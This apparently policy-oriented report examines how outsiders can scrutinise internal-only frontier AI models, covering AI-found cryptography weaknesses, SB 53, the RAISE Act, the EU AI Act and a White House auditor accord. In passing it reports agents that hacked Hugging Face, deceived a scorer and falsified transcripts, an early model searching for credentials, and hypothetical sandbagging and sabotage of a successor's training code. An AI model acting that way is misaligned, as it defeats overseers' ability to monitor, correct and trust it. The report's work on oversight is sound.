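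None of these measures gives an outside assessor earlier access. OpenAI's own staff and models will do the monitoring and testing. Its Safety Advisory Group, which assesses risks and recommends safeguards, consists of employees, and the committee above it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The incident protocol provides for notifying affected parties "where appropriate", which might mean that a company in Hugging Face's position is told sooner. But the plan of action does not commit OpenAI to calling in outside investigators after an incident of any severity, or to giving them access to a prototype before one. OpenAI comes closest in its post of 18 August, where it says it intends to "involve external organizations" as its approach develops, but it doesn't name them or say at what stage they would see a model.

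## Unreleased models that found weaknesses in cryptography

Even if an internal-only model never escapes from a test, it can affect people outside the company by discovering something they need to know. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and software updates. Independent cryptographers and several government agencies learned about these findings before the public did, but there is much less evidence that any of them examined the models.

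### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods that hide secrets in high-dimensional grids that are easy to navigate with the secret key and very hard to navigate without it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose lattice methods for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of its "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind both standards, as Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. The other three papers support the security of some kinds of lattice system, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The article adds that the proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check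 them, and have been verified this way.

On 16 November, Anthropic sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) and the panel's own account. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers.

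The attack is a quantum algorithm that runs in "quasi-polynomial" time. NIST's standards use lattices built from *k* components, each of size *n*. For a fixed *k*, the number of operations the attack needs grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, which is much slower than exponential growth. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would increase the number of digits in that number by about 27%, whereas for an attack exponential in *n* the number of digits would double. Making the components larger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

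The two standards are safe for now because they instead gain strength by adding components while keeping *n* at 256, which also increases the computation the new attack needs. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions. Older attacks need far less computation and are already far beyond practical reach. But the panel expects researchers to improve the new attack soon, and it can't say whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break.

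CIRG recommended that organisations continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine methods that rest on different mathematics. It also urged NIST to standardise more alternatives. Anthropic said its own results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type these standards use.

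NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It gave no technical details, so readers cannot follow its reasoning as they can CIRG's. The two conclusions agree, which is mildly reassuring.

### The weaknesses nobody has described

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Many people assumed the warning referred to the lattice papers. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the discoveries were separate from those papers. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement,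 the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and pose no immediate threat to the public.

The companies did not name the algorithms or the models, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings. They said they had tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Extending such safeguards to internal models is a notable change, though outsiders can't yet tell how well the safeguards work.

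The US government had known for much longer than the public. Private talks had been under way since the summer, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report. The fullest account of what followed is a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, published as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Together with the official statements, these reports suggest the following order:

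| Date (2026) | Who learned or did what |
|---|---|
| From the summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google tell the NSA and the testing body CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics |
| October and November | Anthropic and then Google halt AI cryptography research at the NSA's request; OpenAI also pauses |
| No published date | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learns of the discovery from its US partner |
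| 2 December | Three US agencies tell the public that AI companies have made discoveries |
| 3 December | The NCSC confirms that there is a discovery |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that their researchers found weaknesses while testing unreleased models |

The British confirmation is useful because it came from outside the companies and the US government. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms now in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, and he referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from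 Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of the discovery through classified channels, and Whitehouse didn't say whether his staff had reproduced it or relied on American work.

Everyone else had to guess, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several of the attempts. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main methods in today's web encryption. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. His inference is plausible but uncertain. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance does not call any of the listed algorithms broken or weakened,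 and that none of them was approved for US national security systems in the first place.

### Checking a result and examining a model

An expert can check a model's result without access to the model, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on what wrote it. How hard the check is depends on the kind of result. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, compares two that Anthropic published in July 2026. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. It ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could check that it recovered keys. The other, a faster attack on AES, a standard cipher, was harder to confirm. A machine-checked proof helps in such cases, but a human expert often still has to check that the theorem matches the intended claim.

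CIRG's members read the mathematics behind the lattice attack, used AI models to optimise it, and estimated the computing resources it would need. They don't mention having access to the Claude models that found the attack, and they didn't need that access to decide whether ML-KEM was in danger.

Reviewers would have needed to know more about the models to interpret Anthropic's failed searches. Anthropic said that it had found no better classical attack (one that runs on an ordinary computer) on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG counted this, together with new theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. But how much a failed search shows depends on how capable and persistent the searcher was. A model that was poor at this branch of mathematics, had little time, or deliberately underperformed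 would also have found nothing. A proof checker can't detect this, because a failed search produces no proof. CIRG seems aware of the problem, since it asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they put into each. These records would help reviewers judge a failed search much better, although they would still depend on the company's account.

An assessor examining the model would ask questions on which a correct theorem is no evidence, such as how often the model finds attacks, how much expert help it needs, and which other systems it could threaten. Other such questions are whether the model will help an employee who asks for an attack on a bank's encryption, and whether it would exploit a weakness to get past access controls during its own work. The last is a reasonable concern because early versions of Mythos searched for credentials.

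Nothing public shows that an outside body tested the models behind either disclosure. The companies' joint statement describes only their own testing, and neither NIST's nor CIRG's statement mentions any model testing. An unannounced test is possible, since CAISI has agreements for early access to models and the companies told it about their progress. A METR team working inside Anthropic this autumn also saw data on unreleased models, though no statement about the cryptography findings mentions METR.

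The strongest hint of such a test comes from the Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. On the forum LessWrong, interstice (2026) reposted the text and highlighted a passage saying that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is true, the agency has had a good deal of influence over unreleased models. But the phrase doesn't establish that anyone at the NSA tested them. The agency could have rejected a model after reading the developer's results, or because it feared what the model might do.

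### What advance notice gives governments

Advance notice gave US officials information about internal models that they couldn't have got by waiting for release. It also led the NSA to ask the companies to confine further research to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. At least some of the work stopped for weeks. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports had no such effect, even though METR had studied the company's models in far more depth.

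However, notifying a government provides only limited scrutiny, because the developer decides what to report. The government may hear nothing about dangerous abilities that the company missed or considered unimportant. The companies say they told the US government "promptly", but they have withheld the dates of discovery, so the public cannot check.

The recipient, the NSA, breaks codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that everybody else would want to fix. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, and notes that only people with access to classified information can answer. He also argues that the government's process for weighing secrecy against public safety is biased, and that NIST should speak for the government on such matters instead of the NSA. According to Axios, the NSA warned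 the public sooner than the companies expected, which counts against suspicion of its motives.

Beyond notice, the agency has proposed a "first look" at significant findings and US security clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work, according to Geo News, although Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) cites critics, including industry figures and independent experts, who argue that controls on the research would harm national security. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

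The clearance rule could seriously hinder outside scrutiny. Most academic cryptographers and AI safety researchers have no US clearance, and foreigners might not be able to get one. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own classified work. If companies applied the rule broadly, they could close a whole model to independent assessors because of one of its abilities.

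### How far the case for secrecy goes

There is a strong case for keeping the attack methods from the public. A vendor can often fix a software bug within weeks, and publishing the details after that does little harm. A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics takes years to deal with, because every organisation that uses the algorithm has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline up to the first half of 2027, but US agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish, under an executive order from June. Replacement also doesn't protect old messages, and the NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read once they can.

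Secrecy also has drawbacks. Soghoian warns that frightened organisations may rush a complicated upgrade and take important systems down, and that they can't set sensible priorities without knowing what is weak. Withholding the paper will also no longer prevent an attack if another developer's model becomes good enough to find the same weakness. The joint statement itself cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. These objections are much stronger reasons to tell defenders more about which algorithms to replace first than to publish a working method.

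The argument for secrecy is different when the person asking is a cleared assessor, an outsider whom a government has vetted to handle secrets. An assessor could still leak the attack through carelessness or by being hacked, so a company can reasonably withhold the method from anyone who doesn't need it. But an assessor can ask most questions about the model without knowing the method, including when staff first used the model, what systems it could reach, how they monitored it, whether it ever concealed a result, and how much time passed between the discovery and the report to the government. Some of the answers might help a competitor or a hostile state, for example by revealing how little computing power the discovery took. That risk can justify redacting them from a public report, but it is a weak reason to withhold them from someone already trusted with classified material.

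Query access is difficult because an assessor who can freely prompt a model that finds attacks may be able to make it find the same attack again, so hiding the written method would achieve little. The developer could reduce this risk by having the assessor work on its premises, recording every prompt, and blocking cryptographic research except in a separate test with specially cleared staff. These restrictions would prevent the assessor from fully judging the model's most sensitive ability, but would still permit tests of deception, sabotage and obedience to access controls.

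Someone who stole the weights could also run the model without the safeguards the companies are now adding and ask it for the attack. They might also get other attacks that nobody has reported. Keeping the findings secret therefore depends on how well the companies protect the models that produced them. An assessor could check that protection without learning which algorithm is weak.

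## What California, New York and the European Union require

So far, outsiders have learned about internal-only models because the developer chose to tell them or because the model had attacked somebody. California, New York and the European Union now have rules that require developers, at least in some circumstances, to report on the risks of models they use in-house. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Most of the reports go to governments in confidence, and the rules in California, New York and the EU don't give independent assessors such as METR a right to test models before release.

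### Which of California's duties reach internal use

California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties on internal use apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates.

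Under the Act, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party. It must publish a transparency report by then, and a large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Use by the developer's own staff is not deployment, so a model used only internally never needs such a report. Giving someone a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count either, so a company can let METR test a prototype without having to publish anything. A private release to selected customers normally does count. California's definition of deployment is clearer than Anthropic's policy, which left open whether giving Mythos to large companies was a public deployment.

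Internal use triggers separate duties. Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. Four of the ten subjects it has to cover bear directly on internal models:

- how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
- how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally";
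- how it protects the weights of unreleased models;
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

The Act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

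The large developer must then send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it specifies in writing. The Act doesn't prescribe what the summary contains, so a company could leave out the names of its models, their test results and the number of staff who use them. The duty to summarise "any" assessment is also weak, because the Act doesn't separately require a company to assess each new internal model. How often a company has something to summarise therefore depends largely on the framework it wrote for itself.

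Only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September 2025 analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described amendments to the bill that removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

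That maximum applies to each violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. A large developer is liable if it fails to file a required document, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. For the smallest company in this class, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The ban on misleading statements is probably the best protection against an untruthful summary. However, it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and it can be enforced only if someone discovers that a statement was misleading.

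Employees are the people most likely to discover problems with a model used internally. California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who files a report monthly updates. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. A researcher who only uses the model would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

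### What California has received so far

A large developer on the default schedule should have sent about three summaries by December 2026, but no summaries have become public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for the confidential filing portal, doesn't list the number of submissions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, in December 2025, but such a plan describes how a company intends to assess risk and doesn't contain the assessments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI told the state about the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face, either before or after the attack.

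Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form has to record whether an incident involved internal use. Yet the state said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition has four branches, which makes this easier to understand:

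- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

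Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. Whether the fourth branch applies is arguable. The agents tried to deceive a scorer, and some falsified parts of their transcripts. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so it is hard to call it a test designed to elicit deception of monitors. But the scorer was imaginary, and OpenAI says the logs its monitors saw were unaffected.

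Under the first branch, if someone stole an internal model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Yet theft was the first danger METR listed when it argued that tests at release come too late. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that also covers theft that results in property damage, so an employee who handles risk could have legal protection for reporting an event that the company does not have to report.

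SB 53 has no provision for subpoenas or inspections, and California used other powers to obtain more information about OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026, then subpoenaed the company for details of its model security (Duball, 2 October 2026, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state can use a subpoena to get documents that a quarterly summary leaves out, but this one came more than two months after the damage. On 16 November the state sued, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are and calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI had asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own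 cybersecurity incidents*).

### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced most of the original with California's wording. The amended act shares California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer, deployment, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident, and it requires a published framework on the same ten subjects. The two laws differ in administration, and several of the differences favour the regulator. The table draws on AGORA's copy of SB 53 and on the final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

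| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
| Passing summaries to other public bodies | No provision | Allowed at the office's discretion |
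| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred |
| Registration of developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes, for staff who handle risk | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Annual public report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

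From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. "Develop" and "operate" include internal use. The statement identifies only the company, its addresses, its main owners and some contact people, not its models. A developer that fails to file faces a further penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size.

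New York's office can also write rules. The Act authorises it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it could, without new legislation, require companies to name their most capable internal model or report when staff begin to use it. California's Act gives Cal OES no comparable power over the content of summaries. This may be the most useful difference between the two laws, but only if New York's office uses the power.

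RAISE applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A prototype might not be covered if the company keeps it on servers elsewhere and lets no New York employee use it, although most large developers have staff in the state. The Act exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

### The European Union's harder question

The EU's AI Act regulates both AI "systems" and the general-purpose "models" inside them, and the distinction matters a great deal for internal use. The fullest analysis is *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026), which compares European and American rules.

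The Act mainly applies when a company places something on the EU market or puts it into service there. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", so the Act can cover a company's internal system. But the provision on general-purpose models mentions only placing them on the market. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models would qualify, because staff use them through tools, permissions and connections to other software, which together make a system.

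Two exemptions in the EU's AI Act could put models used only inside a company outside its scope. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that neither exemption should protect a company that uses a model to speed up its commercial development, because that is product-oriented research. They say a model built purely to study how models misbehave could be exempt.

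Their conclusion is plausible for a coding agent that writes software for a product on sale, but weaker for a research prototype. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should also not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the same recital adds that models with "systemic risk" should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so the newest internal models would normally exceed it. A company and the regulator could therefore both cite the recital in their favor. Kwon and Casper call key boundaries in the Act untested.

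For internal use to trigger the Act, the company must also put the system into service in the EU. The Act probably doesn't cover a model that only staff in San Francisco use, but it might if staff in a Dublin office used the same model.

#### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to assess and reduce risk throughout the "entire model lifecycle", including before a model reaches the market, and to reassess when there are material changes to its training computation, the computation it uses while running, or its access to tools. They set their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable.

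Signatories also prepare two kinds of document for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Safety and Security Framework describes the company's procedures in general terms. The Model Report contains the test results for a particular model and the argument for its safety. Measure 7.1 of the Code, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires this report to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models".

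This is the only provision in the three regimes that expressly covers how one model helped to build or supervise others. A report on the released version of Mythos, for instance, would have to cover its use in Anthropic's own research. But a company has to produce a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. By then the work may be months old, and if the company never releases the model, it may not have to produce a report at all. Charnock and colleagues write that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal deployments companies should disclose or make public.

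Kwon and Casper make two claims that are hard to reconcile. They argue that Recital 97 would treat most internally used models as placed on the market, but also that the AI Office would mainly receive the general framework for internal-only systems, because Model Reports depend on a model being placed on the market. If the recital has the effect they describe, companies should owe Model Reports for those models too. If it doesn't, the basis for applying the other duties to internal-only models is also doubtful. A formal position from the AI Office on this would do more for oversight of internal models than most of the Code's detailed measures.

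The Code's incident-reporting commitment also covers a model's whole lifecycle, and it includes serious cybersecurity breaches. The Hugging Face attack fits that description much more easily than it fits any of the four categories in California's definition, if the prototype was within the Act's scope.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses that the European and American rules share. Their analysis predates New York's final amendment, but the amendment contains the provisions they discuss.

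The paper's first objection is that companies may be able to argue that internal systems fall outside the rules. In the two state laws, the undefined word "extensively" appears in only one of the ten items for the published framework, which covers reviewing assessments before deciding to release a model or use it extensively. The paper treats the word as the threshold for regulating internal use, but the item on managing risk from internal use has no such qualifier, and neither does the duty to send quarterly summaries. A company could not withhold a summary because only twenty people use a model, although it might not have assessed the model in the first place. For the EU, the objection is stronger than the paper makes it, because the rules have exclusions for prototypes and internal processes.

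The second gap arises because a developer can alter an internal model at any time. Kwon and Casper describe a system that is assessed in January and then changes every day through February. By March it may be much more capable, but if the company considers each change immaterial, it has no duty to report between the scheduled summaries. This is true under both state laws, which let each developer decide how to determine whether it has "substantially modified" a model. A model could be used internally for as long as Mythos was before its announcement, and that whole period could fall between two quarterly filings. The EU's Code is better in principle because it ties reassessment to changes in the model, but the company still judges whether a change is material.

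Finally, regulators know only what developers tell them about internal models. Both states ask for summaries instead of the underlying evidence, and neither law has a procedure for checking them. Kwon and Casper are right about this, but California's law is weaker than they indicate in one respect. They write that both states can pass reports to other agencies, but California's provision lists incident reports and employee reports and omits the internal-use summaries, which New York's expressly includes. Cal OES therefore has no explicit authority to send a summary to federal specialists if it lacks the expertise to judge it.

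Two features of the laws narrow this gap. New York's regulator knows from registration which companies to ask. The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk, so the notice could in principle arrive while the model is still in training. Whether a company must give notice for a model it never intends to release depends on the Act's scope, which is disputed.

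*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), defends SB 53 more modestly, as a way to generate evidence for later policy. In its account, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. (Contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES.) The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. So far, companies disclose information about their internal use of models, but the state checks very little of it.

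### One model under all three laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue and offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Staff start using the model for programming and AI research on 1 April 2027. The company retires it on 30 June, after 90 days, because a better one is ready. No customer has seen it, and nothing has gone badly wrong. The company files its summaries at the end of each quarter.

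California requires no transparency report, because no third party received the model. The company must follow its published framework from the first day, so it must assess the model if it promised there to do so before extensive internal use. The last summary went to Cal OES on 31 March, the day before staff got access. The next is due on 30 June, the day the company retires the model, so the state first learns about the risk when it is nearly over. It may not learn that this model existed, since the summary can discuss the company's internal models as a group. If the company had chosen a six-month schedule, and if that counted as reasonable, the summary could arrive three months after the model's retirement.

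New York's office would receive nearly the same summary at about the same time. It would already know the company's name and owners from the disclosure statement, and it could have refused a six-month schedule. If it had used its rule-making power to require notice of new internal models, it would have learned of the model in April.

The EU's Act probably doesn't apply if nobody in the company's Dublin office used the model. If engineers there used it to write code for a product on sale, the company has put a system into service for its own use, and under Kwon and Casper's reading of Recital 97, the duties for models with systemic risk follow. As a signatory to the Code, the company would then have to assess the model's risks under its framework and, on the stronger reading, write a Model Report. The company would argue that the model was a prototype. When the successor later goes on sale,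 Measure 7.1 would not by itself require the company to report how it used the retired model to build it, because the measure covers only the uses of the model in the report.

In all three cases, the public would see the company's general frameworks but nothing about the model. California's annual report covers incidents, with company names removed, and there was no incident to include. If the model had secretly planted a flaw in its successor's training code and nobody had noticed, every filing could have been wrong even though the company submitted it honestly and on time.

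### Reporting to a regulator and letting someone test

All of these duties concern documents. The two American laws give nobody outside the company, not even the state, a right to query its models. They require a company's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but do not require it to use them before internal deployment. If a large developer promises outside tests in its framework, it must carry them out or face a penalty for as long as the promise remains there. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

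An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to another Assembly committee analysis, *SB 53*. Those auditors would have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocols, which is closer to document review than to testing. New York's original bill also required an outside auditor, but legislators removed that requirement before passage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

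The EU goes further. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the AI Office may demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. It may also evaluate the model if these are insufficient to judge compliance or if it is investigating systemic risk. It can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission may fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the imagined company, the maximum fine would be $60 million, compared with $1 million in California. These enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

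This power to test models belongs to the AI Office and the experts it appoints, so METR could not invoke it. It also does not let the Office routinely examine each model before release. To use it on an internal-only model, the Office would first have to know that the model exists and win the argument that such models are in scope. The Code separately has signatories arrange independent evaluations of models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company picks the evaluator, and it is again unclear whether internal-only models are covered. Kwon and Casper contrast these arrangements with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

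On 18 November 2026, the California governor's office announced recommendations, not yet law, that would require independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). This would cover prototypes that developers never meant to release. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The governor has already signed two related bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As the governor's office describes them, both laws concern who may assess models, while the requirement that developers admit an assessor is still only a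 recommendation.

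## The White House accord and the Senate bill on access before release

No US federal law requires a developer to give anyone access to a frontier model. Two attempts to bring in outside examiners came on 29 September 2026. At the White House, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and audits. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) In the Senate, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill that would require safety tests before release, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it. Warner's bill would bind companies only once they plan to release a model, whereas the voluntary accord could also cover models that are never released.

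### What the six companies signed

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft are not among them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways;
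- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The fourth layer addresses a weakness, since word of the agents' message board did not reach the OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If a board committee heard directly from the auditors, such warnings could reach the board without going through the executives.

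Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it would break a public promise but not the law, though the accord leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

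### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord itself contained no dates. The White House announced some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for building the technical controls |
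| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for the controls into force, and try to convene the board committee to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the board meeting is only an aim. Companies must also hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts promptly may have little to check the company against, and the company may ask the auditor for help in writing the standards. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) warns that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls. The warning is sound, although her company sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules about who may do this work.

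The Reuters report on the announcement, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, does not name an auditor. Anthropic already has METR employees in its offices with access to internal tools and could plausibly present that arrangement as its third layer. But METR takes no payment for its assessments, so it would be an unusual auditor to "hire".

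### What the auditor would examine, and who would read the findings

Whether the auditor's work covers internal-only models depends on what the accord means by "deployment". If it means making a model available to a third party, as it does in California's SB 53, the auditor's work would not cover a finished model that only staff use, because that model is no longer in training and not yet deployed.

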